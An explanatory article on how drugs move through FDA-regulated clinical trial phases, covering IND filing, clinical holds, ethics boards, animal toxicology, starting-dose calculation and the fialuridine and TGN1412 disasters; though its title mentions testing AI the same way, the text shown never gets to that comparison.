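# Phased Clinical Trials: How Evidence Is Gathered in Stages Before a Drug Is Approved, and Whether AI Can Be Tested the Same Way

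## What the phases are and who lets a trial begin

A clinical trial is an experiment in which researchers give people a treatment under a written plan (the protocol) and record what happens to them. Before a new drug reaches pharmacies, its maker normally runs a series of trials, first in a few dozen people (Phase I), then in a few hundred patients (Phase II), then in up to several thousand (Phase III). In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees the series and then decides whether the drug may be sold. Most other rich countries have a similar agency and use the same phases.

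People who want AI companies to release their models in stages often point to phased clinical trials, in which a product earns wider exposure step by step. That description is roughly right, but the law is looser than most people expect. Apart from the final decision on approval, a sponsor has to wait for FDA only once, before the first trial.

### The exemption and the thirty days

Since 1938, federal law has forbidden companies to ship a new drug across state lines until FDA has cleared it, and since 1962 clearance has required proof that the drug works. Getting that proof requires giving the drug to people, so its maker must ship it to hospitals before it is cleared. Congress therefore let FDA exempt drugs that are going only to researchers. To claim the exemption, the sponsor (the company or institution that runs the drug's development and answers to FDA for it) files an investigational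 new drug application, or IND, formerly called a "Notice of Claimed Investigational Exemption for a New Drug".

An IND for a first trial in humans has three parts, according to National Law Review's *FDA Opens Applications for New Pilot to Shorten Drug Approval Times*. The pharmacology and toxicology part covers what the drug did in the laboratory and in animals. The manufacturing part covers what the product contains and how the sponsor keeps batches consistent. The clinical part contains the protocol and the plan for the people who will take the drug.

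The sponsor then waits 30 days. If FDA raises no objection in that time, the trial may begin without the kind of approval a drug needs. FDA can stop the trial during those 30 days by issuing a clinical hold, an order that can also halt a trial already under way.

When FDA rewrote its rules in 1987, commenters disagreed about what should justify a hold. FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* contains the agency's replies. FDA decided to consider only the safety of participants in Phase I, but in Phase II and III it can also impose a hold if the trial is "clearly deficient in design to meet its stated objectives". Some commenters thought FDA should not stop any trial for bad science. FDA answered that a study that could never support approval exposes people to risk for nothing. Another commenter thought the Phase I rule incoherent, since nobody can judge whether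 a risk to volunteers is acceptable without asking whether the study will teach anyone anything. FDA replied that it wanted fewer obstacles at the earliest stage, that few poorly designed Phase I studies would get through, and that it would still have checked those for safety. A small, badly planned first trial can therefore lawfully go ahead in the United States if it is safe enough.

Sponsors also asked for 48 hours' warning before a hold. FDA refused, because a trial can start 30 days after the filing and its reviewers have little time. It did promise a written explanation within 30 days of the hold, and it can limit a hold to a single investigator where only that person is the problem. If every trial under an IND stays on hold for a year, FDA may declare the IND inactive. It may also end an IND outright, for instance on convincing evidence that the drug does not work. (The proposed version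 of that clause had lost its "not", so that FDA could have shut down a trial because the drug was effective.)

### Ethics boards and consent

A trial also needs the approval of an institutional review board, or IRB. This is a committee of at least five people, usually run or hired by the hospital or university that hosts the trial. It must include someone who is not a scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. The board can reject a protocol, demand changes, or withdraw its approval after a trial has started. It reviews what will happen to the people in a particular study, while FDA's reviewers look at a drug across all its trials.

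Among other things, it checks that participants give informed consent. The researchers must tell each participant that the trial is research and that they can leave at any time without penalty. They must also explain what the trial involves, its foreseeable risks and what other treatments exist. In a first trial, the information about risks is limited because most of it comes from animals.

Other countries divide the work differently. In Australia, according to Mondaq's *The Race For Clinical Trials*, a sponsor notifies the regulator and can start dosing within five to six weeks. The regulator does not review the study data first, so ethics committees decide whether a trial can begin. China's regulator does review the data, but it now offers eligible innovative drugs an answer in 30 working days instead of 60.

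### The three legal phases, and a fourth

*Phases of an investigation*, in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal rules), defines Phase I as the first use of a drug in humans, generally in 20 to 80 patients or healthy volunteers. Its purpose is to find out what the body does with the drug, what the drug does to the body and which side effects appear as the dose rises. It may also provide early evidence of benefit. Phase II consists of controlled trials, which compare the drug with something else, in patients who have the disease. These trials usually involve no more than several hundred people and are meant to show whether the drug works for a particular use and what its common short-term side effects are. Phase III usually involves several hundred to several thousand people. By then the sponsor has preliminary evidence that the drug works, and needs enough further data to weigh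 benefit against risk and to write the label.

Under that text, the phases generally run in sequence but "may overlap", and Phase III includes uncontrolled trials as well as controlled ones. An uncontrolled trial has no control arm, the group that does not get the new drug and shows what would have happened without it. A study that keeps patients on the drug for a year and counts their side effects can be called Phase III. The claim that a drug works therefore rests on its pivotal trials, usually one or two of the Phase III studies, and the Phase III label does not guarantee that those trials are good.

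The statute requires "substantial evidence" of effectiveness for approval, which means adequate and well-controlled investigations from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug does what its label claims. The FDA long took this to mean two pivotal trials and has been moving towards one. Phase IV usually refers to studies that sponsors run after approval, when doctors are prescribing the drug to far more people.

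The phases are ordered this way partly for ethical reasons. Nobody should give an untried compound to 3,000 patients if 40 volunteers could have shown that it damages the liver at the planned dose. But 40 healthy volunteers cannot show that a drug treats heart failure, so researchers have to expose more people to find out, and the first group's experience justifies asking them. Each phase addresses a new question in a larger group, and the rule requires Phase I to yield enough information about how the drug behaves in the body for the sponsor to design a scientifically valid Phase II.

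The 30-day wait applies to the IND and does not recur with each phase. To start a later trial under the same IND, the sponsor submits the new protocol to FDA and gets an IRB's approval. FDA can still impose a hold, but it does not certify that Phase II went well. The 1987 rules instead provide for a meeting at the end of Phase II, where the agency and the sponsor go over the data before the expensive trials begin. Sponsors have good reason to attend, because they could waste a great deal of money on a Phase III program that FDA later finds inadequate. Much of the discipline between phases comes from the prospect that FDA will refuse approval at the end, and from the sponsor's reluctance to pay for a large trial of a drug that looked weak in a small one.

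The regulation gives no durations. FDA's introductory guide for patients lists Phase I as lasting several months, Phase II several months to two years, and Phase III one to four years. In recent publicity, FDA (2026) said first-in-human trials take up to two years to complete in the United States, and Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Makes Case for Overhauling Early Clinical Development to Reclaim US Leadership* (2026) compares this with about nine months in China. It is unclear what the two years cover. National Law Review took them as the time needed to *initiate* a trial, and the figure probably includes much preparation, so it should not replace "several months" as the time volunteers spend in the study.

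| Stage | Main question | People exposed | Typical duration | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal studies | Is it reasonable to give this to a human at all? | None | Varies widely | Sponsor; FDA can block the move to humans with a hold |
| Phase I | What does the body do with the drug, and which doses are tolerable? | Generally 20 to 80 | Several months, longer by some US counts | Sponsor; IRB; FDA, on safety grounds |
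| Phase II | Does it seem to work in this disease, and what are the common short-term side effects? | Usually no more than several hundred | Several months to two years | Sponsor; IRB; FDA, on safety or clearly deficient design |
| Phase III | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | Several hundred to several thousand | One to four years | As in Phase II |
| Phase IV | What happens in ordinary use? | Often thousands | Open-ended | Sponsor; IRB; FDA, which can also withdraw the drug's approval |

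Any participant can also leave, at any stage, for any reason.

### Trials that merge the phases

Sponsors already combine phases. Many cancer trials are labeled "Phase I/II", for example, which means that a single protocol covers finding a dose and then immediately testing it in more patients. FDA has also revised its draft guidance on master protocols, which cover several questions in one plan. *HHS and FDA propose clinical trial reforms to expedite drug development*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, describes basket trials as testing one drug in several diseases, and umbrella and platform trials as testing several drugs.

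The most ambitious version comes from ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds high-risk health research. On 30 September 2026 it launched the SURPASS program, which Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *ARPA-H To Expedite Clinical Trials With SURPASS And Other AI Related Programs* (2026) summarizes. ARPA-H wants a "phaseless design engine" that simulates a trial before it starts, control groups shared by several studies, and statistical methods that stay valid however often researchers check the incoming data. For now SURPASS is a call for ideas, with summaries due on 30 November 2026.

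### Real-time trials

When each phase is a separate study with its own protocol, there is usually a gap between phases. On 28 April 2026 FDA announced an attempt to close this gap. Normally hospitals send their data to the sponsor, which analyses them and submits the results to FDA, sometimes years later. In a "real-time" trial, FDA and the sponsor agree beforehand on criteria for reporting signals about safety and benefit, and FDA sees those signals while the trial is running. The agency hopes eventually to have "continuous" trials with little or no pause between phases.

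The first two trials were AstraZeneca's TRAVERSE and Amgen's STREAM-SCLC. TRAVERSE is a Phase II trial in patients with mantle cell lymphoma, a blood cancer, who have not been treated before. STREAM-SCLC is a Phase Ib trial (a later part of Phase I) in small cell lung cancer. In April, Amgen was still choosing its last sites, but FDA had already received and validated signals from the AstraZeneca trial through a company named Paradigm Health. This is evidence that the data connection works, but not that drugs arrive sooner. Bloomberg Law's *FDA Plans to Speed Up Drug Trials With Real-Time Data, AI* (2026) reported savings of "months, if not years," but that was a forecast by Jeremy Walsh, FDA's chief AI officer. Under the plan, FDA would see only high-level signals, not every patient's records.

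FDA planned to publish selection criteria for a wider pilot in July and choose the participants in August. In its formal request for comments, *AI-Enabled Optimization of Early-Phase Clinical Trials Pilot Program; Request for Information* (2026), FDA went beyond the press release and asked how AI could improve early trials in general. Companies and academics asked the agency to explain what it was trying to achieve, according to RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials*, and in late May FDA (2026) extended the comment period. In *Washington's Clinical Trial Alphabet Soup*, a survey of federal initiatives dated 3 November 2026, the trade editor Schell still listed only the two trials and the request for comments, and wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated a meaningful saving of time.

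### The expedited IND pilot

The other reform concerns how trials begin. On 22 June 2026 the health department, FDA's parent, announced a package named Operation TrialBlazer. It aims to cut as much as a year from early trial timelines, according to BioSpace's *HHS debuts unprecedented initiative to restore American leadership in clinical trials*. The motive is competition with China, which overtook the United States in its share of Phase I trials in 2021, as Mondaq's *FDA Explores Expediting Clinical Trials* notes. The package included a pilot for faster INDs, and FDA launched the pilot's final design on 15 September.

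In the pilot, a sponsor works with a "qualified research institution", such as an academic medical center or a contract research company, which gives expert advice on each of the three parts of the IND. FDA reviews the parts as they become ready, before the formal filing, so a problem that might have caused a hold on day 29 comes up months earlier. FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Expedited IND Pilot Comes Into Focus* also explains that the pilot changes what happens before the 30 days begin. The 30-day period and the legal standards stay the same, and FDA alone still decides on holds.

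FDA set 30 October 2026 as the deadline for applications. It expects to pick eight to ten pairs of sponsors and institutions by 18 December, according to Mondaq's *FDA Launches Expedited IND Pilot Program, Begins Accepting Applications*, and the first INDs should follow in 2027, according to BioCentury's *FDA moving fast on expedited IND pilot* (2026). Even if those INDs go quickly, it will be hard to tell whether the pilot sped them up. FDA is choosing participants competitively and wants sponsors who already have sufficient animal and laboratory data, so those sponsors might well have been fast anyway. FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* also attributes some of the delay to IRB review, contracts with hospitals and the search for participants, all of which can hold up a trial after FDA has let it proceed. The pilot encourages sponsors to start on IRB review and site preparation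 earlier, but it does not remove either step.

A larger change would need action by Congress. FDA has asked lawmakers for an optional, risk-based route into Phase I that would rely more on existing animal evidence and on validated alternatives to animal tests, as Cooley's *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials* (2026) explains. Unlike the pilot, that route would change how much a sponsor must show before the first volunteer takes the drug.

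## Animal and laboratory studies before the first human dose

When a sponsor files an investigational new drug application (IND), usually no one has taken the drug yet, so FDA reviewers have to judge the risk to the first volunteers from nonclinical (or preclinical) studies in cells and animals. The sponsor learns from these studies which organs the drug damages, at what dose, and whether the damage heals once dosing stops. It uses the findings to choose the first human dose and decide how doctors should monitor the volunteers.

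Regulators in the United States, the European Union and Japan recommend the same core studies, listed in FDA's *M3(R2) Nonclinical Safety Studies for the Conduct of Human Clinical Trials* (2010). The list is not legally binding, and sponsors can propose alternatives. They may shorten, postpone or skip some studies of drugs for advanced cancer and other life-threatening diseases that have no effective treatment.

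### What the sponsor tests

Most of the animals go into repeated-dose toxicity studies. Technicians give the drug, usually every day, to groups of animals from two mammalian species, usually rats and dogs. At least one species must not be a rodent. A control group gets no drug and the other groups get different doses. The top dose should be high enough to make the animals ill or, failing that, reach an agreed ceiling, such as 50 times the exposure expected in patients. Afterwards pathologists examine the organs under a microscope, which is rarely possible in human trials.

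Toxicologists use such high doses partly because the groups are small. In some short studies, a group has only three male and three female dogs. A harm that affects one dog in a hundred at the human dose would almost certainly not appear in a group of six, but it may become common at a much higher dose.

Sponsors also run safety pharmacology studies, which check how the drug affects the heart and circulation, the lungs and the nervous system. These studies measure function because a drug can disturb the heart's rhythm without leaving damage that a pathologist could find. Sponsors should generally finish them before the first human dose.

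Genetic toxicity tests check whether a drug damages DNA, which could cause cancer years later. For a trial in which each person takes a single dose, one test for gene mutations is generally enough. This is usually the Ames test, in which researchers expose bacteria to the drug and count how many mutate. If people will take repeated doses, the sponsor adds a test for chromosome damage in mammalian cells or animals. The sponsor should complete the full set of tests before Phase II.

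The length of the animal studies then limits the length of the human ones:

| Longest dosing planned in the trial | Dosing in rodents | Dosing in non-rodents |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 weeks | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 2 weeks to 6 months | As long as the trial | As long as the trial |
| More than 6 months | 6 months | 9 months |

Animal studies therefore continue during the human trials, and each longer study allows a longer trial. Sponsors can sometimes start a trial of more than three months with only three-month animal studies, provided the longer results arrive before any participant passes three months of dosing. Trials longer than nine months don't require longer animal studies, so nine months of dosing in dogs can support a five-year trial. The European Union accepts six months. The requirements for selling a drug are stricter than those for testing it. A drug that patients will take for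 two weeks needs a month of animal dosing before it can be sold, because doctors will give it to far more people with less supervision than in a trial.

A sponsor needs far fewer studies before giving volunteers a microdose, which researchers sometimes use to see where in the body a drug goes. A microdose is at most 100 micrograms in total. It must also be no more than a hundredth of the dose that was harmless in animals, and no more than a hundredth of the dose that has the intended effect. One toxicity study, usually in rodents, is then enough, and the sponsor does not need the genetic tests.

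### Calculating the first dose

FDA's *Estimating the Maximum Safe Starting Dose in Initial Clinical Trials for Therapeutics* (2005) sets out a standard calculation of the starting dose for healthy volunteers. It begins with the no observed adverse effect level (NOAEL), the highest dose at which treated animals show no significant increase in adverse effects over the control group. Toxicologists often disagree about which effects are adverse. FDA's rule of thumb is to count any effect that would be unacceptable in a volunteer taking the first dose, and biologically important changes count even if they are not statistically significant.

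Suppose the NOAEL in rats is 50 mg of drug per kilogram of body weight. Giving a 60 kg person 50 mg/kg, or 3,000 mg, would be dangerous, because small animals generally tolerate more per kilogram than large ones. Toxic doses match better across species when researchers divide them by body surface area. Surface area grows roughly with weight to the power 0.67, so the tolerated dose per kilogram shrinks with weight to the power 0.33 (that is, 1 − 0.67):

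human dose (mg/kg) = animal dose (mg/kg) × (animal weight ÷ human weight)^0.33

For a 240 g rat and a 60 kg person, the weight term is about 0.162. FDA publishes standard divisors so that sponsors don't have to calculate from each animal's weight. The divisor is 12.3 for mice, 6.2 for rats, 3.1 for monkeys and 1.8 for dogs. Dividing the rats' 50 mg/kg by 6.2 gives about 8.1 mg/kg, which FDA calls the human equivalent dose.

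The sponsor calculates a human equivalent dose for each species and normally uses the lowest. If dogs in the same program had a NOAEL of 10 mg/kg, their human equivalent dose would be about 5.6 mg/kg, and the sponsor would base the starting dose on that figure. The sponsor can use another species if it has evidence that the species resembles humans more closely for that drug.

Finally, the sponsor divides by a safety factor, normally 10. In the rat example that gives 0.81 mg/kg, or about 49 mg for a 60 kg adult. This is the maximum recommended starting dose, and a sponsor may start lower.

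The factor of 10 is a convention, which FDA describes as "a historically accepted value." FDA wants a larger factor if, for example, animals died without explanation, the damage was irreversible, toxicity rose steeply with dose, or the drug acts on a target that no earlier drug has tested in people, but it leaves the size of the increase to judgment. The exponent is partly a convention too. Later analyses of the cancer drugs behind the surface-area rule found that 0.75 fitted better than 0.67. FDA kept 0.67 because there are no data showing which exponent works best for NOAELs and because 0.67 gives a lower starting dose. With 0.75, a dose calculated from rats would be about 57% higher.

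The calculated starting dose can be dangerously high if the animals barely respond to the drug. The FDA therefore suggests comparing it with the lowest dose that has the intended effect, and starting lower if that dose is smaller. The standard example is TGN1412, an antibody that caused organ failure in six volunteers in 2006 after monkeys had tolerated far larger doses.

### How often animals give the right warning

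Olson, Betton and colleagues (2000), in *Concordance of the Toxicity of Pharmaceuticals in Humans and in Animals*, pooled records from 12 drug companies on 150 compounds that had caused 221 toxicities in people. Each toxicity was serious enough to end the drug's development, limit its dose, require monitoring of blood levels or restrict who could take it. Company staff reviewed the animal studies and judged whether the drug had affected the same organ in animals.

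Animals of at least one species had shown a matching sign for 71% of the human toxicities (70% in the body of the paper). Non-rodents, mostly dogs, showed one for 63%, and rodents, mostly rats, for 43%. Both showed one for 36% of the toxicities, only the non-rodent for 27%, and only the rodent for 7%. For the remaining 30%, neither showed a matching sign.

Animal studies predicted toxicities in some organs much better than in others. They predicted 91% of the toxicities affecting blood, 85% of those affecting the gut and 80% of those affecting the heart and circulation, but only 17 of 31 affecting the liver and 5 of 14 affecting the skin. Liver and skin toxicities are also serious ones to miss, since more than half of them ended a drug's development, compared with 37% of toxicities overall. Animal studies predicted 75% of the toxicities first seen in Phase I but only 52% of those first seen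 in Phase III.

About 90% of the animal studies that missed a toxicity had raised doses as high as toxicity allowed, so low doses do not explain the misses. The matching of animal to human toxicities was also loose, since diarrhea in dogs could count as a correct prediction of nausea in people.

A bigger problem is that every drug in the sample had harmed someone. The 70% is therefore the sensitivity of animal testing, meaning the share of harmful drugs that it flags. A test that flagged every drug would have a sensitivity of 100%, so one also needs to know how often animals react badly to drugs that people tolerate. Suppose animals reacted to 10% of the harmless drugs. A reaction would then be seven times as likely with a harmful drug as with a harmless one, which would make it a strong warning. If they reacted to 60% of the harmless drugs, it would be only about 1.2 times as likely, and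 nearly useless as a warning. Olson and colleagues acknowledged this gap but considered it impractical to collect the missing data. In any case, a drug that looked too toxic in animals would never have reached people.

Later researchers have estimated such ratios for drugs already on the market. *A big data approach to the concordance of the toxicity of pharmaceuticals* analyzed 1,637,449 adverse events from 3,290 approved drugs and formulations in humans and the five most commonly used animal species. The publisher Elsevier carried out the study with the drug company Bayer and found that the value of an animal test depended on the species and the symptom, according to Pharmaceutical Executive's *Elsevier study probes how animal studies predict human safety*. The review *Animal to human translation* reports that toxicity in dogs is strong evidence of risk to people, but its absence is much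 weaker evidence of safety. Cruelty Free International, which campaigns against animal testing, stresses the second point in *New study on animal drug-testing finds animals poor predictors*, and its reading of the Elsevier study agrees with the dog results. These analyses cannot fully count false alarms, because drugs that companies dropped after bad animal results were never approved and so are missing from the data.

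The harms of drugs that regulators later took off the market are harder to predict from animal studies. Olson and colleagues cite two reviews of such drugs, in which 4 of 24 and 6 of 114 harms had a counterpart in animals. Most of the harms were rare reactions that did not depend on dose, and a study with a few dozen rats has little chance of finding them.

### Fialuridine

In 1993, 15 patients with hepatitis B entered a Phase II trial in which they were to take the antiviral drug fialuridine for six months. *Fialuridine Induces Acute Liver Failure in Chimeric TK-NOG Mice*, by Peltz and Glenn, describes promising results in the first eight weeks, with virus levels falling and few adverse events. But by week 13 the researchers had stopped the trial. Seven patients developed liver failure. Five died, and the other two survived only because they received liver transplants. Some patients fell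 ill after they had stopped taking the drug, according to *TGN1412*, a review that also covers fialuridine.

*Key Challenges and Opportunities Associated with the Use of In Vitro Models* reports that the drug caused no liver injury in mice, rats, dogs and monkeys at up to 1,000 times the human dose. It did damage the animals' bone marrow and hearts, according to the *TGN1412* review, so toxicologists had a warning of harm, but not of harm to the liver.

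Researchers had also found no toxicity in four earlier human trials, according to *The utility of a differentiated preclinical liver model, HepaRG cells*. In one pilot study, 43 patients took the drug for two or four weeks. *2′-Fluorinated nucleoside chemistry for new drug discovery* reports that some patients from earlier trials died within six months of treatment, and that investigators later suspected delayed toxicity. This review is not fully reliable on the case, since it gives seven deaths for the 1993 trial while the other accounts give five.

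Fialuridine resembles a building block of DNA and blocks the enzyme that copies DNA in mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy. Liver cells can probably manage for some weeks with the mitochondria they already have, which would explain the delay. Peltz and Glenn cite some evidence that human mitochondria have a transporter that lets the drug in, and that mouse mitochondria lack this transporter.

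A safety factor of 10 allows for people being somewhat more sensitive than animals. Here even a thousandfold margin was useless, because the animals' livers did not react at all. Today's rules on how long animals must be dosed might have helped a little. For FIAC, a close relative of fialuridine, researchers had dosed monkeys for 90 days and dogs for 30. A six-month trial now requires six months of dosing in two species. But if the drug cannot get into mouse mitochondria, dosing mice for longer would not have revealed the problem.

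Tests using human cells can detect fialuridine's toxicity to the liver. In one laboratory test, about 5 micromolar of the drug was toxic to human liver cells, while rat liver cells withstood more than 100 micromolar. Peltz and Glenn gave the drug to mice with livers made largely of human cells, and the mice developed liver failure. These results are encouraging, but they came after the trial, when researchers knew which organ to test and roughly what to look for.

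### Replacing the animals

In 2022 Congress passed the FDA Modernization Act 2.0, which lets sponsors support an IND with evidence from alternatives to animal tests. In April 2025 House members reintroduced a follow-up, the FDA Modernization Act 3.0, which would direct FDA to fully implement the earlier act, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025).

FDA published its own plan that month, the *Roadmap to Reducing Animal Testing in Preclinical Safety Studies*. It covers "new approach methodologies", which include computer models, tests on human cells and organ chips (small devices in which living cells imitate part of an organ). The agency aims to make animal studies the exception within three to five years. Until then, it encourages sponsors to submit results from the new methods alongside animal data.

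The move away from animal testing has started with monoclonal antibodies, which are often so specific to human proteins that few animals respond to them. Draft guidance from December 2025 would let sponsors replace a six-month monkey study with a three-month one plus an assessment of all the other evidence, and in some cases skip monkey studies. A second draft, from March 2026, explains how to validate an alternative to animal testing. The developer has to define the decision the method will support, show that the method is relevant to human biology, document that it works reliably, and show that it is good enough for that decision.

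*Reducing Animal Testing in Nonclinical Studies* (2026), FDA's report on its own progress, marks every goal "achieved" or "exceeded". The agency expects the antibody guidance to save hundreds of monkeys a year, but it has yet to build the system that will count animal use. A liver chip has reached the final stages of qualification, FDA's formal acceptance of a method for a stated purpose. The first AI tool to qualify, AIM-NASH, helps pathologists score liver biopsies from human trials, so it replaces no animals. Over 15 years, computer models made up 49% of the alternative methods that sponsors submitted, and laboratory tests on cells or tissue made up 44%. The report gives no accuracy figures for either group or for the liver chip.

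FDA argues for moving away from animal testing partly because over 90% of drugs that seem safe in animals are never approved. That figure overstates the problem, since it includes drugs that failed because they did not work, which toxicity studies do not try to predict. The financial savings would also be small relative to the total cost of development. By FDA's figures, a typical antibody program uses 144 primates at up to $50,000 each, or about $7 million out of $650 million to $750 million. Saving time and sparing animals are probably better reasons.

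The scientific argument is stronger. A lack of harm in animals is weak evidence that a drug is safe in people, and tests on human cells can detect dangers that depend on human biology. FDA's main example is TGN1412, because laboratories now use human blood and immune cells to test for that kind of reaction. But these tests vary in quality. The title of the paper FDA cites on TGN1412 states that whole-blood versions "are poorly predictive for TGN1412 cytokine storm".

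However, a chip can only reveal damage to the tissue placed on it, whereas pathologists can examine all of a rat's organs and find harm in one that nobody suspected. FDA acknowledges that validated alternatives exist for skin sensitization and for impurities that cause mutations, but not for developmental toxicity or chronic toxicity, the kind of harm fialuridine caused. A liver chip might well catch the next such drug, but sponsors would need evidence from a test in which the testers did not know which drugs were harmful and which were harmless. Until then, it makes sense to run the new methods alongside animal studies, as FDA suggests, and to drop an animal study where the evidence shows that it adds little.

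The second species may be one such case. NC3Rs' *Review of the use of two species in regulatory toxicology studies* describes an ongoing British project on whether one species could be enough for long-term studies of more kinds of drug. Olson and colleagues' figures suggest dropping the rodent, since 7% of the toxicities were caught only in rodents and 27% only in non-rodents. That would leave the dogs and monkeys, whose use people tend to find hardest to accept.

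## First doses in humans

Once the FDA's 30 days have passed without a hold, the first dose can be given. For most drugs it goes to a healthy volunteer, who takes part for money and has no medical need for the drug. Healthy people sign up faster than patients, according to *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development*, and using them spares patients a short study at doses too low to treat their illness.

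Staff record side effects and, where they can, the drug's effect on its target. They also draw blood many times after each dose and plot the drug's concentration over time. The peak of the curve and the area under it (the total exposure) are more informative than the dose, because two people who swallow the same tablet can absorb very different amounts.

The curve also gives the half-life, the time in which the blood level falls by half. This determines how much the drug builds up with repeated dosing. If the body removes a constant share of the drug per hour, repeated doses eventually raise the level above that of a single dose by a factor of

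1 ÷ (1 − 0.5^(dosing interval ÷ half-life))

A drug taken once a day accumulates if some of each dose is still in the body when the next is taken. Its level eventually reaches twice that after a single dose if the half-life is 24 hours, and about 4.8 times if it is 72 hours. A volunteer who tolerates one tablet may therefore not tolerate a week of daily tablets.

### Rising doses, one group at a time

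Phase I trials in volunteers usually have two main parts. In the first, each person takes a single dose, and each new group gets a higher one. In the second, people take the drug every day for a week or more, again with higher doses for later groups. Sponsors often put both parts into one protocol, together with a test of whether food changes how the drug is absorbed.

The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017) sets out how to give first doses safely. In each group, one person, called the sentinel, takes the active drug before the others. If the trial includes a placebo, a second person can take it at the same time, so the staff don't know which of the two got the drug. The rest of the group waits until the investigators have watched whoever went first and reviewed the data.

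The next group does not take the drug until the investigators have reviewed the previous group's results. They should also recheck all the earlier groups, because a decision to raise the dose may be based on 48 hours of data, and harm may not appear until day seven. The sponsor may lengthen the review period if something unexpected turns up, but needs the regulator's agreement to shorten it.

The protocol must also contain stopping rules. In a trial of healthy volunteers, dosing stops if one person has a serious reaction that the drug may have caused, where "serious" means death, a threat to life, a hospital stay or lasting disability. Dosing also stops if two people in the same group have severe reactions that fall short of this. Investigators may then give only a lower dose. There is also a ceiling on exposure, which investigators compare with the highest level in any individual, because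 an average can hide one person with far too much drug in the blood. The agency considers it inappropriate to raise the dose in healthy people until they can no longer tolerate it.

Europe adopted the first version of this guideline in 2007, the year after a trial in London went badly wrong.

### TGN1412

T cells, the white blood cells that direct many immune attacks, normally need two signals before they act. One comes through the receptor that recognizes the cell's specific target, and the other through CD28, a protein on the cell's surface. TGN1412 is an antibody that binds CD28 so effectively that it activates T cells almost without the first signal, as *Cancer immunotherapy trials* explains. In animals, similar antibodies also increased the number of regulatory T cells, which restrain other T cells. The German company TeGenero therefore hoped the drug would calm autoimmune disease, and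 also considered it for a type of leukemia.

TeGenero calculated the starting dose from animals in the usual way. Monkeys had tolerated 50 mg/kg. Dividing by the standard surface-area factor of 3.1 gives about 16 mg/kg for a human, and dividing again by the safety factor of 10 gives 1.6 mg/kg. The company chose a lower dose of 0.1 mg/kg, a five-hundredth of the dose in monkeys, which was cautious by the conventions of the time.

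On 13 March 2006, eight healthy men took part in the drug's first trial, at a private research unit on the grounds of Northwick Park Hospital in London. Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, who treated the men afterwards in the public hospital, describe the trial in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (2006). Six men received the drug and two received saline. The infusions began at 8 a.m. and took 3 to 6 minutes each, with 10 minutes between men.

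Severe headaches began 50 to 90 minutes after the infusion, and within 95 minutes all six men on the drug had pain in the lower back. They became restless and nauseous, and some vomited. Blood pressure fell after about four hours, and temperatures reached 39.5 to 40°C. The men's T cells had set off a cytokine storm, a surge of the proteins that immune cells use to attract and activate one another. The median level of one of these proteins, TNF-α, rose from about 3 picograms per milliliter to 1,760 within an hour and 4,676 within four. Eight hours after the infusion, the men had lost about 97% of the lymphocytes in their blood. The staff didn't know this at the time because the protocol required them to send the eight-hour blood samples to an outside laboratory.

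After 12 hours one man could not get enough oxygen even with a mask and went onto a ventilator. The doctors feared the same would happen to the others and moved them all to intensive care at 16 hours. All six needed a machine to support their kidneys, and two needed ventilators. They all survived, but the sickest man spent 21 days in intensive care, and tissue died on his fingers and toes.

The 10-minute gaps were much too short. If staff kept to that interval, the sixth man's infusion began 50 minutes after the first man's, when the earliest headache could have appeared, and the eighth man's began at 70 minutes. If staff had waited two hours after dosing the first man on the drug, they would have seen the headache and back pain. If they had waited until the next day, they would have seen organ failure in one man instead of six.

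British regulators found no contamination and no error in how the drug had been made or given. The health secretary convened an Expert Scientific Group under Gordon Duff, a professor of molecular medicine, whose final report made 22 recommendations (Day, 2006, *Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested*). The group wanted the first dose of such drugs to go to one person, with enough time for a reaction to develop before anyone else took it (CORDIS, *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*). It also thought that drugs acting on the immune system might be better tried first in patients who have the disease. Finally, it wanted companies to share information and regulators to have access to independent experts (PharmaTimes, 2006, *Final ESG report recommends new safeguards for first-in-man trials*).

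### Why the monkeys had not reacted

Later research traced the storm to CD4+ effector memory T cells, which have already encountered an antigen and respond quickly. In humans these cells carry CD28, the drug's target. *Translational Rodent Models for Research on Parasitic Protozoa* explains that they do not carry it in the monkeys TeGenero used. A higher dose in monkeys would therefore probably not have exposed the danger either.

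This may not be the whole explanation. *Living in LALA land?* argues that researchers underestimated the end of the antibody that does not bind the target. Receptors on neighboring cells have to hold that end before TGN1412 can activate a T cell. This fits the laboratory work in *"Cytokine storm" in the phase I trial of monoclonal antibody TGN1412* (2007), in which human white blood cells released large amounts of cytokines once researchers fixed the antibody to a surface.

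It is less clear how much of this TeGenero could have foreseen. Suntharalingam and colleagues wrote that nobody had seen this kind of cytokine release in the animal studies. The review *TGN1412* counts a low-level release in monkeys among the warnings that should have prompted more caution, and faults the company for doing too few tests on human cells. Both can be true, since a small rise in cytokines is much less severe than a cytokine storm. But the drug was the first of its kind and was designed to override a safeguard in the immune system, which seems reason enough to take even a small rise seriously.

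### A starting dose based on the drug's effect

After TGN1412, regulators wanted sponsors of risky drugs to consider the lowest dose expected to have any effect in humans, called the minimal anticipated biological effect level (MABEL). Sponsors estimate it from experiments on human cells, how tightly the drug binds its target, and the doses that have an effect in animals.

For TGN1412 one can make a rough estimate from binding alone. The share of target molecules that a drug occupies is

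occupancy = C ÷ (C + K)

where C is the drug's concentration and K is the concentration at which it occupies half of them. For TGN1412 and CD28, K is about 1.9 nanomolar, or 0.28 micrograms per milliliter. A person has about 40 milliliters of blood plasma per kilogram, so a dose of 0.1 mg/kg gives a concentration of about 2.5 micrograms per milliliter. The occupancy is then 2.5 ÷ 2.78, or 90%. The first men to receive the drug had a nearly full dose as far as their T cells were concerned.

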